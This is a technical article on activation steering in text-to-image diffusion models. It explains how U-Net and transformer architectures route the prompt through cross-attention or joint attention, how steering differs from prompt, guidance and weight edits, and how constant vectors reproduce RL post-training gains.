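# Activation steering in text-to-image diffusion models and its dependence on architecture

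## How a prompt reaches the image in U-Net and transformer diffusion models

Activation steering changes what an image generator draws by altering the numbers that pass between its layers while it runs. Most versions add or remove a direction that represents a concept, such as nudity, a cartoon character or a painter's style. The generator's weights and the user's prompt stay the same. The technique comes from work on large language models. One common use is concept erasure, stopping a model from drawing a given object, style or kind of content.

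The best-known steering method for text-to-image diffusion models, CASteer, acts on the outputs of cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters models such as Stable Diffusion 1.4. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 have no such layers. *SafeRoPE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls safety methods made for the cross-attention modules of U-Nets "structurally incompatible" with these newer models. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) draws the milder conclusion that researchers have to work out again where to intervene when a model has no cross-attention layers.

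The phrase "cross-attention modules of U-Nets" covers two properties of a model. The backbone is the type of network that removes the noise, either a U-Net or a transformer. The text route is how the prompt enters that network. These vary separately, so a claim about one is not evidence about the other.

### From noise to picture

Nearly all these models work on a compressed image, an approach introduced by *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). An encoder turns a picture of $H \times W \times 3$ numbers into a smaller grid of $h \times w \times c$ numbers, called the latent, and a decoder turns a latent back into a picture. In Stable Diffusion, each side shrinks by a factor of eight, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each position. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use sixteen numbers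 per position, which lets the decoder recover more detail.

The generator proper learns to undo noise. During training, the developers take the latent $x_0$ of a real picture, mix in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, and have the network $\epsilon_\theta$ predict the noise from the mixture:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon, \qquad L = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2 .$$

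Here $t$ is the noise level, $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the proportions of the mixture, and $c$ is the prompt. To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise and repeats a denoising step, in which the network predicts the noise in the current latents and the sampler removes part of it. The random seed fixes the starting noise, so two prompts run from the same seed start from identical latents, and any difference between their activations at the first step must come from the prompts.

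Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 are flow models, which are close relatives. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, mix picture and noise along a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$. The derivative with respect to $t$ is $\epsilon - x_0$, a velocity that stays the same all along the line, and the network learns to predict this velocity instead of the noise. Generation then runs from $t=1$ down to $t=0$ in small steps:

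$$z_{t-\Delta t} = z_t - \Delta t \; v_\theta(z_t, t, c).$$

Generating an image takes more than one step because the predicted velocity changes during sampling. Many images are compatible with the same noisy latent, and the network can only predict an average over them. Esser and colleagues compared 61 training formulations and found that the flow versions lost less quality than the others as the number of steps fell, but a few dozen steps are still normal.

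Plain sampling tends to follow the prompt loosely, and classifier-free guidance is the usual remedy. It requires a network that can also work without a prompt, so the developers blank out the text in some of the training examples. For Stable Diffusion 3, Esser and colleagues zeroed the output of each of three text encoders independently with a probability of 46.4%, which leaves about one training step in ten with no text at all. At each denoising step the sampler then runs the network twice and extrapolates. In the notation of Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*,

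$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \emptyset) + s\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \emptyset)\big).$$

A scale of $s=1$ gives ordinary sampling, and a larger $s$ exaggerates whatever the prompt changes. The correction applies to the network's final prediction, leaves its internal activations unchanged, and roughly doubles the computation per step.

Distillation reduces this computation by training a new model to imitate a slower one. *NanoFLUX* (2026) describes the process for FLUX.1, the model family that Black Forest Labs released in August 2024. The company first distilled the guidance of its larger FLUX.1 [pro] into FLUX.1 [dev], so that a single pass per step gives a guided result. It then distilled FLUX.1 [dev] into FLUX.1 [schnell], which needs only four steps. In their steering experiments, Konovalova and colleagues run dev for 28 steps with a guidance scale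 of 3.5 and schnell for four steps with the scale at zero. The term "distilled model" normally refers to models distilled to need fewer steps, such as schnell or SDXL Turbo, so it excludes dev even though dev's guidance comes from distillation.

### The U-Net and the diffusion transformer

In every model, the network inside the loop takes a noisy latent, a noise level and a prompt, and returns a prediction of the same shape as the latent. For years the standard choice was the U-Net, which consists mainly of convolutions, operations that combine each position with its neighbours. The first half of the U-Net shrinks the grid in stages while giving each position a longer vector, and the second half expands the grid again. Skip connections carry activations from each stage of the first half directly to the matching stage of the second, so fine detail does not have to pass through the middle.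 The middle, where the grid is smallest, is the bottleneck, and the literature calls its activations h-space.

Peebles and Xie replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the architecture behind language models, and called the result the diffusion transformer (DiT). A DiT cuts the latent into square patches and turns each patch into one vector, called an image token. A latent of side $I$ with patches of side $p$ gives $(I/p)^2$ tokens, so a 32 by 32 latent with 2 by 2 patches becomes 256 tokens. A stack of identical blocks processes the tokens, and a last layer turns them back into patches. The sequence never gets shorter. *MMDiff* (Akarken, Kupyn and Rupprecht, 2026) describes FLUX.1 as keeping 1,024 image tokens at a width of 3,072 through every layer. With FLUX.1's compression, that many tokens correspond to a 512 by 512 pixel picture.

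A transformer has no stage that stands out as the place for high-level content. In *Fine-Grained Perturbation Guidance via Attention Head Selection*, Ahn, Kang and colleagues (2025) wanted to deliberately weaken parts of a model. Earlier work on U-Nets had simply picked the middle block, but the layout of Stable Diffusion 3, a transformer, suggested no such choice, so they searched among individual attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer. Some models are hybrids. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) describes U-ViT as a transformer with long skip connections between shallow and deep layers.

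Both backbones rely on residual connections. A layer does not replace its input; it computes an update and adds it:

$$X^{\ell+1} = X^{\ell} + R_\ell(X^{\ell}).$$

A layer's "output" can mean either the update $R_\ell$, which holds only what that layer contributes, or the state $X^{\ell+1}$, which holds the sum of everything so far and is passed to the next layer. Intervening on the update is not equivalent to intervening on the state.

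Both backbones also contain self-attention, which lets distant parts of the picture influence each other. From every token the layer computes three vectors by multiplication with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. Stacked as rows, they form matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and the layer returns

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V ,$$

where $d$ is the length of a query. The product $QK^\top$ compares every query with every key, and the softmax turns each row of comparisons into positive weights that sum to one. Each token's result is the average of all values under its row of weights. Real layers run several such operations in parallel with different matrices. These are the heads. The layer joins their results and multiplies them by an output matrix $W^O$.

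### How the prompt enters: cross-attention

A text encoder, usually a pretrained network with frozen weights, splits the prompt into text tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns one vector for each. Stable Diffusion 1.x uses the text encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to give matching captions and images similar vectors. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 also use T5, a Google language model trained only on text. According to *DiTailed* (2026), Qwen-Image takes its text vectors from a vision-language model instead.

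Rombach and colleagues brought these vectors into the U-Net through cross-attention. Let the image have $N$ positions at a given layer, with activations $\varphi(z_t)$ of shape $N \times d_\varphi$, and let the prompt have $M$ tokens, with encoder output $\tau(y)$ of shape $M \times d_\tau$. Writing tokens as rows, the layer computes

$$Q = \varphi(z_t)\,W_Q \in \mathbb{R}^{N\times d}, \qquad K = \tau(y)\,W_K \in \mathbb{R}^{M\times d}, \qquad V = \tau(y)\,W_V \in \mathbb{R}^{M\times d}$$

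and applies the attention formula. The weights form an $N \times M$ table with one row per image position and one column per text token. At the full resolution of a 64 by 64 latent, with CLIP's 77 tokens, that makes 4,096 rows and 77 columns. The result has shape $N \times d$, and after the output matrix it joins the image activations through a residual connection.

A cross-attention layer adds a weighted mix of text values at each image position, and the image affects only the weights. The layer's output is therefore the prompt's contribution at each position, which makes cross-attention an obvious place to change it. Every cross-attention layer reads the same encoder output, which does not depend on the noise level. A given layer therefore computes the same keys and values at every denoising step, and only the queries change.

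### How the prompt enters: joint attention

Esser and colleagues argued that feeding a fixed text representation into the network is not ideal, and designed a transformer in which the text changes along with the image. They named it MM-DiT, for multimodal diffusion transformer. Text and image tokens each form a stream, a sequence of states that runs from block to block with its own weights, and the two streams meet in a single attention operation. The layer computes queries, keys and values separately for the $M$ text tokens and the $N$ image tokens and stacks them:

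$$Q = \begin{bmatrix} Q_t \\ Q_i \end{bmatrix},\quad K = \begin{bmatrix} K_t \\ K_i \end{bmatrix},\quad V = \begin{bmatrix} V_t \\ V_i \end{bmatrix} \;\in\; \mathbb{R}^{(M+N)\times d},$$

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right) \in \mathbb{R}^{(M+N)\times(M+N)}, \qquad \begin{bmatrix} Y_t \\ Y_i \end{bmatrix} = AV .$$

The table of weights now has four parts: text to text, text to image, image to text and image to image. For the image rows the result is

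$$Y_i = A_{it}V_t + A_{ii}V_i .$$

The first term resembles the output of a cross-attention layer. But the two terms share one softmax, so a larger weight on the text means a smaller weight on the rest of the image. Although the terms can be written separately, the operation outputs only their sum, so no layer in the model outputs the prompt's contribution alone.

The text rows $Y_t$ have no counterpart in cross-attention. They carry information from the image back into the text stream, so the state of the word "dog" after ten blocks depends on the image so far and on the noise level. The text stream affects the image only through later attention operations. The decoder never receives the text tokens, so changing them after the last block would have no effect.

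FLUX.1 takes this design further. Black Forest Labs published the code but no technical report on the architecture, and much of what is commonly known about it comes from *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025), an unofficial reconstruction from the source code. The prompt can have up to 512 T5 tokens. A linear layer brings text and image tokens to a common width of 3,072. The first 19 blocks are double-stream blocks, which have separate weights for text and image tokens. The remaining 38 are single-stream blocks, which join the tokens into one sequence and apply the same weights to all of them. *ReFlex* (2025) gives the same counts. The text tokens thus stay in the sequence to the end, but they have their own weights only in the first third of the network.

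*DifFRACT* (2026) describes how a double-stream block works. The block normalises and rescales each stream, computes its queries, keys and values, and joins those of both streams for one attention operation, the only step where the streams exchange information. It then splits the result and adds each part to its own stream. A small feed-forward network per stream, which treats every token separately, then makes a second update of the same kind.

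### Modulation and the pooled text embedding

The rescaling in that description is modulation, and it is a second way into the network. Peebles and Xie used it to tell the first diffusion transformers the noise level and the kind of object to draw. From a conditioning vector $z$, a small network computes a shift $\beta$, a scale $\gamma$ and a gate $\alpha$ for each half of a block. *Image Editing Models are Numerical Solvers* (2026), which reuses the mechanism for a condition of its own, writes the attention half as

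$$\tilde h = (1+\gamma(z)) \odot \mathrm{LN}(h) + \beta(z), \qquad h' = h + \alpha(z) \odot \mathrm{Attn}(\tilde h).$$

$\mathrm{LN}$ is layer normalisation, which brings each token's activations to a standard mean and spread, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The feed-forward half follows the same pattern with three more vectors. The gates are zero at the start of training, so each block initially passes its input through unchanged. Modulation is restricted to applying "the same function" to all tokens, as Peebles and Xie put it. It can push the whole picture towards a style or a subject, but the conditioning vector alone cannot specify where things go.

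Modulation is enough for DiT because its condition is one of ImageNet's thousand class labels. Peebles and Xie tested the alternatives on their largest model. Modulation gave better images than cross-attention with fewer operations per pass, 118.6 billion against 137.6 billion. After 400,000 training iterations, its FID, a measure of distance from real images, was almost half that of a version that appended the condition as extra tokens. The result does not carry over to prompts, because a sentence with several objects and their positions does not fit into one vector as a label does.

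Text-to-image models can still send a summary of the prompt through the modulation. Besides its token vectors, CLIP returns a pooled text embedding, a single vector for the whole prompt. Stable Diffusion 3 joins the pooled vectors of two CLIP encoders, with 768 and 1,280 dimensions, into a 2,048-dimensional vector that enters the modulation with the noise level. Esser and colleagues note that this vector retains only coarse information about the text, so the attention layers also receive a sequence of 154 tokens, 77 from CLIP and 77 from T5. In FLUX.1, the T5 tokens go into joint attention and CLIP supplies only the pooled vector. Greenberg found that FLUX.1 adds the vectors for the noise level, the guidance scale and the pooled text, and derives the modulation from their sum.

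U-Nets use modulation too. Earlier U-Nets already used adaptive normalisation to bring in a condition, and SDXL, a larger U-Net model with a second text encoder (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023, *SDXL*), adds a pooled text embedding to the vector for the noise level. Intervening on attention in SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.1 therefore leaves this path from prompt to image untouched.

### Backbone and text route as separate choices

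| Model | Backbone | Text route |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | U-Net | cross-attention |
| SDXL | U-Net | cross-attention; pooled text embedding as a second route |
| PixArt-α, SANA | transformer | cross-attention |
| Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 | transformer | joint attention; pooled text embedding through modulation |
| FLUX.1 | transformer, 19 double-stream and 38 single-stream blocks | joint attention; pooled text embedding through modulation |
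| FLUX.2, Qwen-Image | transformer | joint attention |
| DiT, SiT | transformer | no text; class label through modulation |

PixArt-α and SANA are the most useful models in the table for testing claims about steering because they have a transformer backbone but keep separate cross-attention layers. If a method works on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SANA but not on FLUX.1, the cause is more likely to be the text route, whereas a method that also fails on SANA points to the backbone. SiT, which trains the DiT network as a flow model, allows another check because it has no text tokens. FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, the main open releases of 2025, match FLUX.1 in these two columns, so joint attention is not limited to one model family.

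A single network can combine both routes. Google's Imagen has a U-Net backbone, and *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) lists two kinds of text layer in Imagen's first stage: cross-attention layers at grid sizes of 16 and 8, and hybrid attention layers at 32, 16 and 8. A hybrid layer adds the text's keys and values to those of the image's self-attention, so text and image share one softmax, as in FLUX.1. However, the hybrid layers do not update the text tokens, so Imagen has no equivalent of a text stream.

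In a nearly controlled comparison, Esser and colleagues also trained several networks on the same captioned images. These included a transformer with cross-attention, a transformer that processes text and image tokens in one sequence with shared weights, and MM-DiT, which uses separate weights for text and image tokens. MM-DiT did best on validation loss, CLIP score and FID. The cross-attention model outperformed the shared-weight model, so joint attention alone did not produce the gain. These results explain why developers who wanted images to match their prompts better moved away from cross-attention. Esser and colleagues did not test how easily the models can be steered.

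### How researchers measure the effect

Researchers evaluate steering by checking whether the concept was removed or added and whether everything else stayed the same, often using the same few automatic measures.

The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches a text. It is the cosine of the angle between CLIP's vectors for the picture and the text, and many papers multiply it by 100. Konovalova and colleagues report a score of 31.59 for unmodified FLUX.1 [schnell] on 5,000 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The same unmodified model scores 28.01 on prompts about the cartoon dog Snoopy. Erasing a concept should lower the score against the concept's name but leave the score against ordinary captions about the same.

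FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares two sets of images. An image-recognition network turns every image into a vector. One then computes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of each set and takes

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right).$$

A lower FID means that two sets of images are more alike. Peebles and Xie warn that small implementation details shift the value, and Esser and colleagues compute it on CLIP's vectors rather than those of the usual Inception network, so figures from different papers are rarely comparable. Steering papers use FID in two ways. They compare generated images with real photographs to estimate image quality, and they compare a model's images from before and after an intervention to measure how much has changed. The change should be small for unrelated subjects and may be large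 for the erased one.

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares two images by passing both through a pretrained network and summing the differences between their activations, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. It suits pairs of images generated from the same seed with and without steering, where a lower value means steering changed the image less.

Most papers test for unsafe content with I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts, each with a seed, that tend to produce inappropriate images. The prompts fall into seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity. The papers then run NudeNet, a detector of exposed body parts, on the generated images. They usually report the number of detections above a confidence threshold, which Konovalova and colleagues set at 0.6. One image can add several detections to the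 total. By this count, the unmodified schnell produces 612 detections over the whole set and dev produces 605.

The Q16 classifier also covers the other categories. It judges whether each whole image is inappropriate, and the usual metric is the percentage of images it judges inappropriate. Unmodified schnell scores 40.63% overall on I2P, ranging from 32.40% for harassment prompts to 50.70% for sexual ones.

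## What counts as activation steering

Activation steering means changing a model's internal activations during generation, by a rule fixed beforehand, to change a chosen property of the output. This excludes changes to the prompt, the network's final prediction and the weights. The rule can make changes of different size and direction for different activations.

### Origins in language models

The standard recipe comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They took multiple-choice questions and ran each one twice through Meta's Llama 2, once followed by the letter of an answer that shows some behaviour, such as sycophancy, and once by the letter of the opposite answer. At a chosen layer $L$ they recorded the activation $a_L$ at the answer letter and averaged the differences over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

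$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-)\in\mathcal{D}} \big[a_L(p,c^+) - a_L(p,c^-)\big].$$

The two versions of a question differ only in the final letter, so subtracting their activations removes most of what is unrelated to the behaviour. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages these differences over hundreds of pairs, which makes the vector $v$ less noisy than one from a single pair of prompts, as used in the earlier method Activation Addition. As the model generates its answer, CAA adds a multiple of $v$ at every position after the user's prompt.

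The effect varies by behaviour. In the 13-billion-parameter chat model, adding the vector for corrigibility (accepting changes to oneself) at layer 13 raised the average probability of the matching answers from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the probability of sycophantic answers, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it was meant to raise it. Larger multipliers made the model's free-form text worse.

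Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, included such interventions in a wider programme of locating concepts in activations and then controlling them. They caution that a direction that predicts a concept well may still fail to control it. A classifier's high accuracy at detecting nudity from a layer's activations is therefore weak evidence that steering there will work.

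For image generators, a contrastive prompt pair replaces the two questions. The prompts differ only in whether they name the concept, and both are run from the same seed.

### The five choices in a steering method

A steering method consists of a site, a direction, a rule of change, a strength and a schedule. Users of *DreamReader* (Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), a software toolkit for steering experiments, specify nearly the same components.

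The site is the layer output that changes and, in a joint-attention transformer, the token stream. The direction usually comes from averaged differences, but it can also come from a classifier or from training. The two commonest rules are addition and projection. With $h$ for an activation, $s$ for the steering vector and $\alpha$ for the strength, they are

$$h' = h + \alpha s \qquad\text{and}\qquad h' = h - \frac{s^\top h}{\|s\|^2}\, s .$$

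Addition moves every activation by the same amount, regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a weakness of CAA. Suppose $s$ has length one and two image tokens have components of 5 and 1 along it. Subtracting $3s$ leaves 2 in the first token but pushes the second to −2, past the point where the concept is absent. Projection sets both to zero, so it suits erasure, but it cannot introduce a concept. Zou and colleagues also use a conditional rule, $h' = h + \mathrm{sign}(h^\top s)\,s$, which amplifies the existing component along $s$, whether it is positive or negative.

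The third kind of rule is a map, a function that computes the new activation from the old one. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) moves activations along a learned curve. When the curve is a straight line, the method is the same as adding a fixed vector.

The schedule determines which denoising steps the change applies to and whether every step uses the same vector. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) uses a different vector for each combination of layer and step. To find each vector, it trains a logistic regression to separate, for example, "old" from "not old" in the activations, then rescales the regression's coefficients to length one. The vector is multiplied by $\alpha$ and added to the activations, so the person in the picture looks older if $\alpha$ is positive and younger if it is negative.

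With classifier-free guidance, this method changes only the pass that receives the prompt. At a guidance scale of 4.5, the guided prediction is 4.5 times the prediction with the prompt minus 3.5 times the prediction without it. A vector that changes only the prediction with the prompt by $\Delta$ therefore changes the guided prediction by $4.5\Delta$, compared with $\Delta$ if it changes both predictions by that amount. The same reported $\alpha$ can thus correspond to interventions of very different size.

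### Prompts, guidance and weights

Prompt editing changes the words that go into the text encoder. Prompt Sliders, a comparison method in *FreeSliders* (2025), replaces words with a learned embedding for each concept, and the user can adjust how strongly each embedding contributes.

Semantic guidance, the method of *SEGA* (2023), changes the network's final prediction, as classifier-free guidance does. At every step it runs the network once more on a description of the concept, subtracts the prediction without a prompt, keeps only the largest entries of the difference (1 to 5% of them suffice), and adds them to or subtracts them from the guided prediction. In one demonstration, *SEGA* computes the vector for "glasses" on a single image, then adds it while generating images from other prompts, and the faces in those images have glasses. This comes close to activation steering because the vector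 has a direction, a strength and a schedule, but it acts on the network's output rather than on activations inside it. Semantic guidance therefore works with any architecture that uses classifier-free guidance. Architecture matters only when a method has to choose a place inside the network.

Other methods change the weights. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion) fine-tunes the model until its predictions move away from a concept. UCE (Unified Concept Editing) directly calculates new key and value matrices for the cross-attention layers. *Concept Sliders* (2023) trains a LoRA, a small low-rank addition to the weight matrices. It uses pairs of before-and-after images, fitting the LoRA to the "after" images when it is added to the weights and to the "before" images when it is subtracted. The user can then choose how strongly the LoRA acts and from which denoising step, much as in steering.

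The boundary between weights and activations is thinner than it looks. If a layer multiplies its input $z$ by $W$, a weight change gives

$$(W + \Delta W)z = Wz + \Delta W z ,$$

so it also adds something to the activation, though what it adds depends on the input. The simplest LoRA, of rank one, has $\Delta W = b a^\top$ and adds the fixed direction $b$ in the amount $a^\top z$. Projection likewise subtracts a fixed direction in an amount that depends on the input, which is why developers can sometimes fold it into the weights. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* proves a related result for a simplified attention model, in which rank-one changes to the value or output matrices confine all resulting shifts to a single direction. Whether a method counts as steering therefore depends on how it makes the change, and the resulting image may be the same either way.

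### Attention maps and text encoders

*Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* changes activations but has no steering vector. It generates two images from the same seed, one from the original prompt and one from an edited prompt. At each step it copies the cross-attention weights from the first run into the second but keeps the values computed from the edited prompt. This keeps the layout the same when the user changes "lemon cake" to another kind of cake. Copying at every step can be too restrictive. For example, a bicycle that should become a car remains a bicycle, so the method lets users stop copying after a chosen step.

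The copied weights preserve the layout, and the new words produce the edit. Because the weights belong to one particular image and do not represent a concept that could be added to another, this is not activation steering in the sense used here.

A second operation in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* is harder to classify. To make "a fluffy red ball" more or less fluffy, it multiplies the attention weights of the word "fluffy" by a number $c$ between −2 and 2. If $M_{ij}$ is the weight of word $j$ at image position $i$ and $V_j$ is the word's value vector, the output $o_i$ of an attention head becomes

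$$o_i' = o_i + (c-1)\,M_{ij}V_j .$$

This amounts to adding a vector to the output of cross-attention, and the vector is larger where the word already had a large weight. The operation fits the wording of the definition, but the vector comes from the current prompt, so it cannot add or remove a concept that the prompt does not name, such as "fluffy" when that word is absent. Reviews usually separate it from activation steering. *Attention in Diffusion Model* (2025) classifies it as control of attention maps, and *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) distinguishes such methods from edits to h-space.

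The output of the text encoder is another borderline site, since it is an activation of the whole generator but not of the denoising network. Konovalova and colleagues change it along with the transformer's text states. They use pairs of prompts such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style" to build one vector for the pooled text embedding and others for the text tokens inside the transformer. Prakash and colleagues also list text encoder blocks as possible sites. Changing the encoder's output this way counts as steering, because a stored direction changes an activation while the generator runs, but researchers should specify the site. The encoder runs once per image, so a change there normally affects all denoising steps alike, and its success does not show that anything inside the denoising network can be steered.

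### Reinforcement learning and constant vectors

*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with reinforcement learning (RL) post-training, which normally changes the model's weights. The model generates images, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring images more likely. Some rewards predict human preference (PickScore, HPSv2.1). Others check whether requested text is legible (OCR) or whether the right objects appear in the right arrangement (GenEval).

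Meral and colleagues took publicly available RL-tuned models, went back to the base model of each, froze its weights and added constant vectors to the block outputs:

$$\tilde h^{\,\mathrm{str}}_{\ell,i} = h^{\,\mathrm{str}}_{\ell,i} + \alpha\, s^{\,\mathrm{str}}_{\ell,p,k} .$$

The vector depends on the block $\ell$, the stream (image or text), the guidance pass $p$ (with or without the prompt) and the step bin $k$ (the early or late half of the denoising steps). It is the same for every token $i$, prompt and seed. In the main experiments, $\alpha$ is 1.

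Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M) has 24 blocks. That gives 24 image outputs but only 23 useful text outputs, because the last block's text output has no effect on the image. Each vector has 1,536 entries, so the total is

$$47 \times 1{,}536 \times 2 \text{ passes} \times 2 \text{ step bins} = 288{,}768 .$$

The LoRA trained with RL on the same model has 18.8 million parameters, 65 times as many. FLUX.1 [dev] runs a single guided pass and has 76 block outputs of width 3,072, with a total of 466,944 parameters.

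Meral and colleagues trained the vectors, without using the reward, to make the steered base model's predicted velocity match the RL-tuned model's on noisy versions of images from the RL-tuned model. For comparison, they also computed vectors the usual way, by averaging the difference between the two models' activations. The table shows the share of the RL-tuned model's reward gain that each set of vectors recovered. Wan2.1 and Wan2.2 are video models.

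| Base model | Reward | Averaged vectors | Trained vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | PickScore | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| SD3.5-M, RL without a penalty for drifting from the base model | PickScore | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| SD3.5-M | OCR | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| SD3.5-M | GenEval | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | PickScore | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | HPSv2.1 | 79.0% | 96.3% |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | HPSv3 | 59.3% | 111.9% |
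| Wan2.2-5B | rule-based score | 60.8% | 89.8% |

The share can exceed 100% because the vectors imitate the tuned model's predictions, not its score. The Wan2.2 figure is the least certain, with a 95% interval from 76.2% to 105.6%.

The gap between the last two columns matters for every later claim that some layer cannot be steered, because an averaged vector may fail at a layer where a better vector would work. On OCR, the part of the trained vectors perpendicular to the averaged ones kept 96% of the trained vectors' gain, so averaging had largely missed the direction that worked.

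In a further test on SD3.5-M, RL trained only the vectors, starting from zero. The vectors achieved 103.6% of the RL-tuned model's gain on PickScore and 104.6% of its gain on OCR. In a comparison, 25 raters showed no detectable preference between images made with the vectors and those from the RL-tuned models.

It is surprising that the same vectors can help a model write "Tacos Save Lives" on a truck and "Honor Above All" on a shield. The explanation lies in joint attention. Suppose image token $i$, with query $q_i$, gives a total weight $m_i$ to the text tokens, and a steering vector shifts every text key by $\delta_K$ and every text value by $\delta_V$. In a head of width $d$, the new weight $m_i'$ satisfies

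$$\frac{m_i'}{1-m_i'} = \frac{m_i}{1-m_i}\; e^{\,q_i^\top \delta_K/\sqrt d},$$

and the head's output changes by

$$o_i' - o_i = (m_i'-m_i)\big(\bar o_i^{\,\mathrm{txt}} - \bar o_i^{\,\mathrm{img}}\big) + m_i'\,\delta_V ,$$

where $\bar o_i^{\,\mathrm{txt}}$ and $\bar o_i^{\,\mathrm{img}}$ are the weighted averages of the text and image values. A constant shift therefore changes how much each image token draws on the text, by an amount that depends on its query, and the text itself supplies the prompt-specific content. The formulas are exact only for equal shifts, and normalisation in SD3.5-M makes the shifts differ somewhat between tokens. An experiment supports the account all the same. When Meral and colleagues let the image tokens read text keys and values from the unsteered model, only 20.5% of the vectors' OCR gain and 10.5% of their PickScore gain remained.

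Cross-attention behaves differently because its softmax covers only text tokens. Adding the same vector to every key therefore has no effect on the attention weights, so only a shift of the values changes the output, by adding the same vector at every image position. In a test on Wan2.1, which has cross-attention layers, adding a constant to the text input of each of these layers recovered 95% of the HPSv3 gain on 64 prompts. Adding a constant to the key input alone recovered 1%.

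The frozen model with added vectors is activation steering by the definition above, with reward as the chosen property. The RL-tuned model is not, because its changed weights shift each token differently. The title is therefore stronger than the experiments support. Constant vectors recover most of the gain, but Meral and colleagues do not claim that RL needs them or that its weight updates have low rank. When they reduced the RL-trained LoRAs to rank one, 43.1% of the PickScore gain and 62.8% of the OCR gain remained. All eight models were also trained with one family of RL methods, policy gradients, and the two video models were the only ones of six candidates with a clear gain to recover.

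The results on SD3.5-M and FLUX.1 are direct evidence that adding fixed vectors can substantially change the output of a joint-attention transformer. However, these vectors improve legibility or general appeal rather than adding or removing a named concept. They do less well when the model has to learn something new. Meral and colleagues invented six people and taught each to FLUX.1 [dev] with DreamBooth, a method that fine-tunes a model on a few pictures of one subject. Images steered with constant vectors resembled the person in general look but did not have the right face. The vectors recovered 68 to 83% of the gain in facial similarity, whereas a LoRA with the same number of parameters recovered 81 to 91%.

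## Steering the bottleneck of a U-Net

Researchers first found where to steer diffusion models by working with U-Nets that take no text input. In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) used models that each generate one kind of image, such as faces, dogs, churches or bedrooms. They wanted to edit a photograph, for example to make a face smile, without changing any weights. They found that the bottleneck worked best for this and named its activations h-space.

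### Why a shifted prediction cancels out

Kwon and colleagues use DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh noise between steps. Run backwards, it finds the starting noise that would produce a given photograph, and run forwards from there it reproduces the photograph almost exactly. Each step uses the network's noise prediction $\epsilon_\theta$ twice, first to estimate the clean picture and then to add back a little less noise than before:

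$$P_t = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta}{\alpha_t}, \qquad x_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}P_t + \sigma_{t-1}\,\epsilon_\theta .$$

Suppose an intervention shifts the prediction by $\Delta\epsilon$ in both places. The first term of $x_{t-1}$ falls and the second rises, which leaves

$$\Delta x_{t-1} = \Big(\sigma_{t-1} - \frac{\alpha_{t-1}}{\alpha_t}\,\sigma_t\Big)\,\Delta\epsilon .$$

Neighbouring steps have almost the same $\alpha$ and $\sigma$, so the bracketed term is close to zero. In a common schedule of 1,000 small steps, it is about −0.004 where picture and noise have equal weight. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the shift has a negligible effect, and their example images look the same with and without it.

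Their remedy, the asymmetric reverse process (Asyrp), uses the shifted prediction only for the estimate of the clean picture. With $\Delta h_t$ for the vector added at the bottleneck, a step becomes

$$x_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}\,P_t\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t \mid \Delta h_t)\big) + \sigma_{t-1}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t).$$

A given shift of the prediction now moves $x_{t-1}$ nearly 200 times as far at the same point in the schedule. However, the U-Net has to run twice at every step, because the sampler uses both the shifted and unshifted predictions.

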